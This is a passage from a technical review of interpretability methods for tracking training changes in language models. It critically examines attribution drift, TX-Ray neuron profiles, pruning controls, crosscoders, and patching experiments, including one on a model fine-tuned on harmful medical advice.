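Choosing cases because they failed at the first checkpoint can produce an apparent improvement even if the model learns nothing. For example, if Δ is randomly +2 (a failure) or −2 (a success) for each of 100 prompts at every checkpoint, the model fails on about 50 of them each time. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that fail at the first checkpoint starts with an average Δ of 2. At the next checkpoint, about half of them have switched to −2, so the average is close to 0, and it stays there. The same would happen to the relevance scores that add up to Δ.

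Real models are less random than this, but their answers do fluctuate. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that a model's answer to a question can switch between right and wrong during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Depending on the model and benchmark, models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one. These figures may include real forgetting as well as random fluctuation.

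Tan and colleagues kept only cases where Δ was greater than 1. This protects against rounding errors of up to about 0.5 in the scores. But it makes the selection effect worse, because it favours prompts on which the checkpoint happened to do especially badly.

If the fluctuations at successive checkpoints are unrelated, all of the artificial improvement comes immediately after the checkpoint used for selection, which is where Tan and colleagues found the largest shift in relevance. The model was probably also learning quickly then, so the shift may be partly real, but their data can't separate the two causes. Selection is a much less likely explanation for the changes between steps 8,000 and 10,000 and after preference optimisation, so those changes are better evidence that training changed what the model relied on.

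The researchers could remove most of the selection effect by selecting failures at step 1,000 and starting the curve at step 2,000. They could also follow prompts on which the first checkpoint succeeded. Selection alone would make results on these prompts look worse over time, so an improvement would be convincing.

### Explanation drift

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, proposes a way to date when a model's explanations stop changing. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs, or passes through the training data. One task was to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences and the other was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar applied gradient times input to the same 500 validation examples and ranked the tokens in each by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs. Explanation drift at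 epoch t is

D_t = average of (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the rank correlation between a text's token scores after epoch t and after epoch t − 1. The drift is 0 if the order of the tokens never changes.

Rank correlation gives unimportant tokens as much weight as important ones. In a text of ten tokens, swapping the top two gives a drift of 0.012, while reversing the bottom five gives 0.242. Ignoring the signs of the scores also hides some important changes. A token whose score goes from 0.6 to −0.6 keeps the same rank, even though it now counts against the label instead of for it.

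The stabilisation epoch is harder to defend than the drift itself. Dhayalkar defines it as the first epoch t for which the average of D_t and D_t₊₁ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. It was epoch 3 in all eight settings, which combine two models, two tasks, and training data with and without an artificial shortcut. Dhayalkar interprets this as evidence that explanations stabilise early.

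But any steadily falling curve gives the same result. Drift compares two epochs, so a run of five epochs has four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If D₂ > D₃ > D₄ > D₅, the median is (D₃ + D₄)/2. The average starting at epoch 2 is (D₂ + D₃)/2, which is higher because D₂ is larger than D₄. The average starting at epoch 3 is (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals the median, so epoch 3 always passes. The following invented curves illustrate this.

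| D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Median | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.885 | 0.895 | 0.885 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.015 | 0.26 | 0.015 |

In the second row, the explanations are still changing almost completely at the end of training. In the third, they have hardly changed since epoch 2. The formula gives epoch 3 as the stabilisation point for both. If the same kind of curve continued for nine epochs, stabilisation would come at epoch 5, even if the first five epochs were identical to those of the shorter run. If each of the two drift values had to be below the median, a run of five epochs would always stabilise at epoch 4.

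The agreement among the eight settings therefore gives no evidence of early stability beyond the fall in drift. Drift may have fallen only because the weights were changing less from one epoch to the next. A threshold from outside the run would be more informative, such as how much explanations differ between two finished models trained with different random seeds. A researcher could then check when drift falls well below that level.

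### Detecting a shortcut

Dhayalkar's experiment with an artificial shortcut used another measure that doesn't depend on this threshold. Dhayalkar added a marker to the start of about 80% of the training examples, using a different marker for each label, so the models could learn to predict the label from the marker. The validation examples had no markers. Dhayalkar measured the marker's share of the total attribution in 200 training examples that contained one. This share peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained fairly high.

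Repeated explanations are useful here because examples without markers can't directly show how much a model relies on the markers. Accuracy still gave some warning, since at epoch 3 it was between 1.7 and 4.6 points lower than in the matching runs without markers, but someone with only the affected run could not have made that comparison.

The marker's share also needs a baseline, because the marker came at the start of the text and Kamp and colleagues found that some attribution methods favour the first token even when a model has learned nothing. Measuring the share given to a meaningless word in the same place would show how much of the marker's share comes from position. Deleting the marker and measuring the change in the model's output would test the model's reliance on it more directly.

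Dhayalkar also knew which token to watch. If the shortcut is unknown, a researcher could list the words whose average attribution rose most between two checkpoints. This would avoid the main complaint about probes, since the researcher wouldn't have to name the words in advance, but it would find only shortcuts that occur in the chosen texts.

### Knowledge that the inputs never call on

Comparing heatmaps of ten thousand film reviews from before and after fine-tuning could show much about how a model's use of those reviews had changed, as long as both versions compute the score being explained. For example, the heatmaps might show that the model had begun to rely on adjectives and stopped relying on actors' names. They would not show whether it could still complete a sentence about rivers from Wikipedia, because none of the reviews requires that knowledge. Adding Wikipedia sentences would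 help with rivers, but nobody can prepare texts for everything a model might lose, just as nobody can prepare questions about every fact it might forget.

A model can also learn something new about a word without relying on it more. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at one checkpoint and "Canberra" at the next. "Capital" and "Australia" might receive most of the relevance both times, so the two heatmaps could look the same even though the model had learned the right answer. Explaining the difference between the scores for "Sydney" and "Canberra" would reveal the change, but a researcher would need to know in advance which two answers to compare.

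A heatmap also cannot show whether a fact has been forgotten or is only hidden. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, attribution could have identified the words in each question that favoured a wrong answer, but it could not have shown that the right answer was still recoverable.

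## Neuron profiles built from a whole corpus

Rethmeier and colleagues proposed TX-Ray in 2020 to describe a model's neurons rather than explain its outputs. They run a whole corpus through the network and profile each neuron by the words it responds to most strongly. They then compare the profiles from two checkpoints to see which neurons changed. They don't have to choose a property to test or a prediction to explain, and the comparison still works when fine-tuning has replaced the output layer.

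### From activation maximisation to TX-Ray

The idea comes from research on images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, described a neuron by the input that excites it most, a technique they called activation maximisation. If h(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, they looked for

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where the fixed length ρ prevents the search from raising the activation just by making every pixel value larger. They started from a random image and repeatedly changed its pixels in the direction that increased h. Most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. A simpler option was to pick the existing images with the highest activations, but Erhan and colleagues pointed out that a researcher would then have to decide how many to keep and how to combine them.

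Text is difficult to change gradually because there is nothing halfway between two words, so TX-Ray uses real text and averages over the examples. Erhan and colleagues started with a neuron and looked for the input that activated it most. Rethmeier and colleagues reverse this search in TX-Ray, starting with a token and looking for the neuron that responds to it most strongly. The procedure has three steps.

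1. Run the corpus through the network. At every token, record which neuron has the highest activation, and how high it is.
2. For each neuron, average the recorded activations separately for each distinct token.
3. Divide these averages by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a neuron has the highest activation three times in a small corpus, twice at "good" (0.8 and 0.6) and once at "great" (0.7). Its average activation is 0.7 for each word, so its profile is half "good" and half "great".

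To compare two profiles p and q of the same neuron, Rethmeier and colleagues use the Hellinger distance,

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

where i runs over all the tokens in either profile. The distance is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. If "awful" has replaced "great" after fine-tuning, the two profiles over "good", "great" and "awful" are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). "Good" adds nothing to the sum and the other two words add 0.5 each, so the distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

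A researcher can rank neurons by this distance and read the profiles of those that changed most. Rethmeier and colleagues also count the distinct tokens in each profile and take a shorter profile as a sign that the neuron has specialised.

Averaging by token gives rare words a lot of influence. Suppose a neuron has the highest activation 1,000 times at "the" and once at "quixotic", always at 0.8. Each word makes up half of its profile. If another neuron has the highest activation at "quixotic" in the next checkpoint, the distance is 0.54, although only one of 1,001 responses has changed. If the profile counted every occurrence, the distance would be 0.02. A researcher could estimate how much of a distance is this kind of noise by splitting the corpus in half and comparing each neuron's two profiles at a single checkpoint.

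### The experiments on the LSTM

Rethmeier and colleagues applied TX-Ray to the 1,500-neuron LSTM they had pretrained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned on film reviews. They call a neuron shared if it has a profile in both model versions they compare.

| Versions compared | Text | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| After passes 1 and 48 of pretraining | Wikipedia | 544 |
| After passes 48 and 49 of pretraining | Wikipedia | 1,335 |
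| The pretrained network on old and new text | Wikipedia and reviews | 1,323 |
| Before and after sentiment fine-tuning | Reviews | 675 |

The rise from 544 to 1,335 suggests that the network settled down during pretraining. But the checkpoints are 47 passes apart in the first comparison and only one pass apart in the second, so we would expect more sharing in the second even if the network changed at a constant rate. It would be fairer to compare the sharing between passes 1 and 2 with the sharing between passes 48 and 49.

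At least 1,335 neurons had a profile after pass 48, and only 544 of them also had one after pass 1. At least 791 gained a profile in between, so at most 709 of the 1,500 neurons could have had one after pass 1. Fewer than half of the neurons, then, had the highest activation at even one token early in training. Much of the increase in sharing comes from more neurons having a profile.

The comparison between Wikipedia and the reviews uses the same weights for both, so any difference between a neuron's two profiles must come from the text. A neuron whose Wikipedia profile consists of words that never occur in film reviews may have no profile on the reviews, or a completely different one, even though the neuron hasn't changed. Restricting both profiles to words that occur in both collections would remove only part of this effect, because the shared words also appear in different contexts.

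Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how misleading a single corpus can be. For neurons in the last layer of an unmodified BERT model, they found the ten sentences in each of four collections that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across the four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone who compared the first two collections without knowing that the model was the same might have concluded that training had made the neuron respond to historical events instead of questions about songs.

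The fine-tuning comparison avoids this problem because it uses reviews both times. Besides the 675 shared neurons, Rethmeier and colleagues found 740 that had a profile only before fine-tuning and 85 that had one only afterwards. They regard the 740 as neurons that the network stopped using when it learned to classify sentiment. All 1,500 neurons had a profile before or after fine-tuning, but the number with one fell from 1,415 to 760.

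### A neuron without a profile can still be active

A neuron loses its profile as soon as it no longer has the highest activation at any token, though it may still respond strongly to many of them, so "abandoned" is too strong a word. Saxena (2020), *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, a master's thesis by one of TX-Ray's inventors, unintentionally illustrates the problem with the activations of seven neurons for the question "What is your name?", on a scale from −1 to 1. Saxena counts neuron 7 as "dead" because it never has the highest activation. Yet it reaches 0.963 at "your", just below neuron 1's 0.985. It also reaches −0.999 at "is", which the procedure ignores because it selects the highest value rather than the largest in magnitude.

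A neuron can lose its profile without changing. Suppose neuron A responds to "good" at 0.80 and neuron B at 0.79. If fine-tuning raises B's response to 0.81 and leaves A's unchanged, "good" moves from A's profile to B's. If "good" was the only word on which A had the highest activation, TX-Ray would count A as abandoned. The loss of 740 profiles could therefore mean that hundreds of neurons stopped responding to reviews, or that a smaller number began responding slightly more strongly than the rest.

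A researcher could distinguish these cases by comparing each neuron's average activation, positive and negative, before and after fine-tuning. Rethmeier and colleagues released code that can record all activations, but they used only the highest one in their paper.

Another limitation is that TX-Ray attributes each activation to the current token. In an LSTM, a neuron might respond strongly at "film" because the previous word was "terrible". Its profile would list "film", misrepresenting what the neuron detects. According to *Feature Visualization*, a guide to methods like activation maximisation, optimising an input can separate what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies it, which real examples alone can't do.

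Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of research on individual neurons, describe a neuron that real examples suggested was a detector of horse racing. Text that Poerner and colleagues generated to activate the neuron showed that it responded to racing in general. Sajjad and colleagues also warn that such text is often nonsensical and hard to interpret.

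### What the pruning experiment supports

Rethmeier and colleagues tested whether each of their neuron groups mattered by removing it from the fine-tuned network and measuring the network's F1 score on test reviews.

| Neurons removed | Share of the network | Change in test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 740 with a profile only before fine-tuning | 49% | +2.80% |
| 85 with a profile only after fine-tuning | 6% | −3.87% |

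The best evidence that the profiles contain useful information is that removing almost half of the network did no harm, while removing a much smaller group of neurons did. The profiles therefore seem to separate neurons that the sentiment classifier depends on from neurons that it doesn't.

The 2.80% improvement is less certain, because there is only one figure for each group, which doesn't show how much the effect would vary between networks trained from different random starting points. But even if removing the 740 neurons truly has no effect, the network could still classify reviews without them.

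The experiment also needs a comparison with random neurons, because neural networks often have many neurons they don't need. Sajjad and colleagues cite a study by Dalvi and colleagues in which at least 92% of the neurons in pretrained language models were unnecessary for a given task. Removing 740 random neurons from the LSTM might also have done little damage. Similarly, the drop after removing the 85 neurons shows that the network used some of them, but not that they mattered more than any other 85 neurons with a profile.

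*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons whose activity predicts whether a model will answer incorrectly. Switching off nine of these neurons lowered a Gemma model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. As a control, switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which neurons were chosen.

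The pruning experiment also does not show that the 740 neurons held knowledge from pretraining that fine-tuning had made irrelevant. The researchers could have tested this by removing the same neurons from the pretrained network and measuring how much worse it predicted the next word. If removing 740 random neurons hurt its predictions at least as much, there would be little reason to think that these neurons were especially important to what the network had learned from Wikipedia.

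### A second test, on translation

Few later researchers have used TX-Ray, and the survey by Sajjad and colleagues does not include it in its main table of methods. The most substantial later test, Saxena's thesis, is not independent because Rethmeier co-supervised it.

Saxena trained a network with 512 neurons to reproduce English sentences, then to translate English into German, French and Spanish in turn, using 40,000 sentence pairs for each language. Before each new language, Saxena removed the neurons that had never been the most active at any token, expecting this to improve the translations. In separate runs, Saxena added up each neuron's activations over the test text and removed the 51 neurons with the lowest or highest totals. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1.

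| Neurons removed before each new language | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2133 | 0.2055 | 0.2308 |
| All that never had the highest activation | 0.0535 | 0.0638 | 0.0865 |
| The 51 with the lowest total activation | 0.1993 | 0.1732 | 0.1432 |
| The 51 with the highest total activation | 0.1096 | 0.0960 | 0.0452 |

Removing the supposedly dead neurons cut the scores by 63% to 75%. For German and French, the scores fell further than when the 51 neurons with the highest totals were removed. There may have been far more than 51 "dead" neurons, so this comparison doesn't show which kind matters more per neuron. But removing truly inactive neurons would have made little difference, however many there were.

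Saxena suggests that the pruning method worked for sentiment because the classifier only had to choose between two labels, whereas a translation system has to choose each word from a whole vocabulary. This is plausible, since a two-way decision probably requires less information. A neuron without a profile may therefore be dispensable for one task and essential for another, so a missing profile isn't enough to show that a network has stopped using the neuron.

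### Parts of speech without a baseline

Each part-of-speech tag's share of the activation mass (the total of the recorded activations) was similar to the tag's frequency in the text. Rethmeier and colleagues take this as evidence that the LSTM learned parts of speech early.

Such a match can arise without any learning. TX-Ray records one activation per token, so a tag's total is the number of tokens with that tag multiplied by their average recorded activation. Suppose 60% of the tokens are nouns and 40% are verbs, and the highest activation averages 0.9 at nouns and 0.8 at verbs. The nouns' share of the mass is

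(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 63%,

which is close to 60% whether or not the network can tell nouns from verbs. If the average were the same for both, the match would be perfect. A network with random weights could therefore produce a similar result, but Rethmeier and colleagues did not report this baseline. Studies with probes provide better evidence that language models learn parts of speech early.

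A more informative test would look at which neurons respond to which tags, rather than at the total. If some neurons had the highest activation almost only at nouns, and this was much less common in an untrained network, we could conclude that training had taught the network something about nouns. But a neuron might specialise in a few frequent nouns rather than nouns as a class, so the researcher would also need to check its response to nouns absent from its profile.

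Probes depend on labels throughout, but TX-Ray needs them only to summarise neurons' word profiles in grammatical terms. It doesn't need labels to identify the neurons whose profiles changed most, which is an advantage when nobody knows what to look for. When a researcher does use labels, their errors carry over into the result.

### Are single neurons the right unit?

A profile is easy to interpret if the neuron responds to one kind of word, but many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds. If a neuron's profile contains both legal terms and names of vegetables, its average describes neither well. If the neuron then stopped responding to vegetables, the profile would change a lot even if its response to legal terms stayed the same. A pattern can also be spread over many neurons, and Sajjad and colleagues point out that methods like TX-Ray, which examine each neuron separately, can't detect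 such patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give a further reason for doubt, because in their test individual neurons in BERT were no more meaningful than random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Two annotators agreed that the top ten sentences had a common pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences, so the patterns were not imaginary.

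Later evidence is more favourable to neurons, if researchers choose the right ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They looked at neurons inside the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. About 200 of these neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. When the researchers used the blocks' outputs instead, they needed about 100 times as many units for a comparable result.

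Their suggested explanation is that a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately inside a feed-forward block, which favors using individual neurons for individual patterns. The block then mixes the neurons together in its output, where nothing favors lining up patterns with single numbers. This may also explain why neurons did no better than random directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, which examined the output of BERT's last layer. The LSTM in the TX-Ray experiments is more like the inside of a feed-forward block, since it computes each number in its state with nonlinear functions that act on that number alone. Its neurons may therefore be reasonable units to study, although nobody has tested this on the LSTM.

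*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the learned features of transcoders, networks that imitate a feed-forward block using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as consistent in meaning as transcoder features, but they were noticeably less consistent when the comparison included weaker activations.

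This partly supports ignoring weak responses, as TX-Ray does. But TX-Ray records the highest activation at each token even when it is weak for that neuron, and neurons are most likely to mix meanings in their weak responses. A better filter would keep only the tokens at which a neuron's activation is close to its own maximum.

Neurons are much worse at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether the text that most strongly activated each unit contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features, but for almost none with neurons. TX-Ray would miss these phrases in any case, because it records one token at a time.

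Following a neuron through training also requires assuming that neuron 500 at one checkpoint corresponds to neuron 500 at the next. This is reasonable over short periods, because each update changes the weights only slightly. *TopK Language Models* (2025) tracks one neuron over successive checkpoints as it comes to respond selectively to the word "work". Its models keep only the strongest activations in some layers, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

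Over a whole pretraining run, the correspondence between individual neurons at different checkpoints can become weak even when the model's specialisation by subject area hardly changes. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks the neurons of OLMoE by importance at 36 checkpoints, from early pretraining to the final chat model. The rankings at the first and last pretraining checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.337. However, the sets of neurons that mattered most at the first checkpoint overlapped by 70.5% for texts from the same area and 20.8% for texts from different areas, and this gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points throughout pretraining.

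## Shared features and interventions across checkpoints

TX-Ray's neuron profiles can mislead because one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, and because neuron 500 late in training may have little in common with neuron 500 at the start. Sparse autoencoders address the first problem, and crosscoders extend them to address the second.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a representation x by computing an activation for each learned feature, then adding up the features' directions in proportion to their activations:

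f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + b′.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and column i of D is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero for each token. The set of features, called a dictionary, usually has many more entries than the representation has numbers, so legal terms and vegetables can each have a feature even if they share a neuron.

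### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A researcher could train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, but each autoencoder starts from random weights, so feature 12 in one has no special relation to feature 12 in another. One autoencoder may also use three features to represent what another represents with one. Researchers can sometimes match features after training, as *sparse features through time* reports for checkpoints of a small Pythia model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, expected such matching to be difficult in practice because of the randomness in training. Their crosscoder learns the matching as it learns the features.

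A crosscoder has a separate encoder E_c and decoder D_c for each checkpoint c, but only one set of activations. All checkpoints read the same text, and the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b), x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

Its loss is

L = Σ ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ,c‖,

where dᵢ,c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, the sums run over checkpoints and features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Longer directions cost more. If a feature helps to rebuild only one checkpoint's representations, training shrinks its direction at the others towards zero.

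Two checkpoints share a feature if it is active on the same text in both, even if its direction has changed. In the earlier example, the noun–verb signal moved from one axis to another, and the old probe's accuracy fell to chance. A crosscoder can represent both checkpoints with one noun feature that has a different direction in each.

The relative decoder norm measures where a feature belongs:

‖dᵢ,₂‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖).

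It is 0 if only the first checkpoint has the feature, 1 if only the second has it, and 0.5 if the feature's directions are equally long in both. Lengths of 0.2 in the first checkpoint and 0.6 in the second give 0.75.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models and used the length of a feature's direction to measure how strongly each checkpoint represented that feature. To check this measure, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. Probe error tended to be smaller when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

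Some features were already present in the randomly initialised network and later faded. Until around step 1,000, the loss fell quickly while the models learned little more than the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Most of the other features began to form around that step, when features' directions also turned by almost 90°. The directions turned more slowly afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) likewise reports that features in two Pythia models reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than later.

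Ge and colleagues also found that the features for one particular task appeared in a sensible order. To choose "are" in "The teachers near the desk are", a model has to connect the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the model's performance.

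### From word endings to grammatical classes

*Crosscoding Through Time* tracks subject-verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion weights each. The researchers chose checkpoints around the times when accuracy or the middle layer's representations changed most. Pythia's accuracy had levelled off at over 90% by 4 billion training tokens. The researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including the last one at 286 billion tokens.

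To find the features that mattered for agreement, they used sentence openings with one correct and one incorrect continuation, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has". For each opening, they computed

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct).

A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when its activation is set to zero. If m rises from −2 to −0.5, the effect is 1.5 and the feature was helping the model choose correctly. The relative indirect effect compares two checkpoints:

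|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|).

With three checkpoints, each receives a share of the total. The researchers estimated the effects with integrated gradients, which avoids switching off thousands of features one at a time. These are the shares for some of Pythia's features:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
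| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and endings gave way to features for grammatical classes. Many features mattered mainly at 4 billion or mainly at 286 billion tokens, even though accuracy was about the same at both. The model was therefore still changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had stopped improving. OLMo showed a similar trend up to 3 trillion tokens, although it kept more features for surface details such as line breaks.

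BLOOM learned from text in many languages, and the researchers conclude that its features for single languages merged into shared ones. The best evidence is that the ten most important features for each language overlapped more at the last checkpoint than at earlier ones, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi's overlap with other languages came mostly from punctuation. The individual examples are less clear evidence of merging, since a feature for relative pronouns in five languages, including Arabic, already mattered as much at the first of the three checkpoints as at the last.

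To check the estimates, the researchers switched off the ten most important features for each type of sentence, one at a time. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual difference between checkpoints, compared with 0.79 for the relative decoder norm. This supports using integrated gradients here. But the relative indirect effect ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next gets 0.5, the same as a feature whose effect stays the same.

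The dictionary is also less complete for later checkpoints. Replacing Pythia's representations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. The features in the table may therefore leave out much of what the final model uses.

A crosscoder learns its features from unlabelled text, so researchers don't have to choose linguistic properties in advance. But each crosscoder has 16,384 features, too many to read through, so the researchers here used labelled sentence pairs and an attribution method to decide which ones to read. This selection would have missed any feature that changed greatly but had no effect on agreement.

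### Shared features that look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the usual crosscoder loss can make shared features appear to belong to only one model. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and identified two causes.

First, the penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 whenever it is present, and it contributes 2 to the chat model's representation and 0.4 to the base model's. With λ = 1, the best length d for the chat model minimises (2 − d)² + d, which gives 1.5. The best length for the base model minimises (0.4 − d)² + d, which gives 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, which wrongly suggests that chat training created the feature.

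Second, the crosscoder may store a shared feature twice, once for each model. A single feature with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 when its activation is 1. Two copies with the same activation, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, also have a total penalty of 2, so the loss does not favor the single feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took a feature's direction in the chat model and calculated the multiplier that best fits it to each model's representations. In the numerical example, the best multipliers are 0.4/1.5 for the base model and 2/1.5 for the chat model, a ratio of 0.2. A truly new feature should give a ratio near 0. They applied this test separately to the part of the representation that the crosscoder had rebuilt and the part it had missed. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed at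 least one of the two tests.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and drops the penalty on length. Storing a feature twice now uses two of those activations instead of one. Most of the features this version assigned to the chat model passed the tests, including several for refusing requests and one for false statements by the user. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that exclusive features tend to be hard to interpret. False exclusivity may partly explain this, since Minder and colleagues found that the features most affected by the two errors were also the least interpretable.

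They then tested whether the features mattered by adding them to the base model's representations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of each response, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output probabilities, while the other half closed 6%. But over whole responses, the part of the representation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as everything in its dictionary.

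*Crosscoding Through Time* uses the loss that causes these errors, and its relative indirect effect metric does not correct for them. If a feature's direction has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint, switching the feature off there has no estimated or measured effect. Shrinkage exaggerates a real difference, because it happens only where the feature was weaker, but duplication can create a difference where none exists. The general shift towards grammatical classes is therefore more credible than the claim that any one feature belongs to a single checkpoint. The probe test by Ge and colleagues is a better check, because a probe might still detect a feature whose direction had shrunk.

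Even an accurate crosscoder can't always show that a feature is new. If an existing feature comes to respond to different text, its old and new activations no longer match, and the crosscoder has to treat it as two features. Minder and colleagues regard this as an open problem. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with a dictionary for the original model and fine-tunes it along with the model, so each feature can be traced back to an earlier one.

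### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, make an argument close to the one from 2020. An explanation of the later checkpoint alone can't show whether a pattern is new. Subtracting the explanations of two checkpoints shows what differs, but the difference may have no effect on behaviour, or any further training might have produced it. They conclude that an explanation should cover both checkpoints and the training between them, and that researchers should test it with interventions and control training runs.

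They illustrated this by fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights on harmful medical advice that played down symptoms. They measured how often the model recommended urgent care in 93 emergencies, using a list of key phrases. For comparison, they trained a placebo model with the same settings on correct medical advice.

They also patched representations between checkpoints. While one model generated its answer, they replaced its representation at a chosen layer with the other model's, then let the remaining layers run. They patched layer 22 of 24, where the two models' representations differed most, and layer 3 as a control.

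| Model | Urgent care recommended (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | 10.8 |
| Placebo | 36.6 |
| Harmful, with layer 22 from the original | 22.6 |
| Harmful, with layer 3 from the original | 7.5 |
| Original, with layer 22 from the harmful model | 10.8 |
| Placebo, with layer 22 from the original | 28.0 |

The placebo model's increase was not statistically significant, and its rate was 25.8 points above the harmful model's. Since the two models differed only in the quality of the advice they learned from, these results are strong evidence that the harmful advice caused the drop.

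Patching layer 22 restored 11.8 of the 18.3 points lost, and the reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by the full 18.3 points. The effect of the harmful training is therefore largely present in the representation at layer 22, but the changes that caused it may have been made in earlier layers. The patch replaces the result of the first 22 layers' computation, and only two layers remain, so it is unsurprising that patching has a large effect. Patching every layer in turn would show where the effect of the training builds up.

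Choosing a layer was also harder in larger models. In three of them, with 4 to 14 billion weights, the representations differed most at the last layer, where patching would just reproduce the other model's output. The team used a second similarity measure to choose earlier layers for two of these models and returned to the third-to-last layer for the other.

### "Headache", "mild" and the concepts that disappeared

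For one prompt, Ciaperoni and colleagues used integrated gradients to score how much each word contributed to the response. In the harmful model, "headache" had the highest score. The score for "mild" increased the most from the original model to the harmful one in all three repetitions of the fine-tuning, but explaining only the harmful model would not have shown this.

The result suggests that the harmful model relies more on words that play down symptoms. But it comes from a single prompt, and the scores appear to describe each model's own response, so part of the increase could come from differences in the wording of those responses. Replacing "mild" with "severe" in many prompts would test whether the word affects the advice.

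They also trained one sparse autoencoder on layer 22 of both models. Among the 20 features whose average activation changed most, eight had become less active, including features for confusion and for acute injuries. None of these eight was among the 20 most active features in the harmful model, so an analyst who looked only at those 20 would have missed them. A longer list might have included some of them, but the analyst would still have needed the original model to see that they had become less active.

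The labels for these features are rough. The feature labeled "Acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures" became less active, while the one labeled "Poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies" became more active. The labels overlap so much that it is hard to say which concept the model lost.

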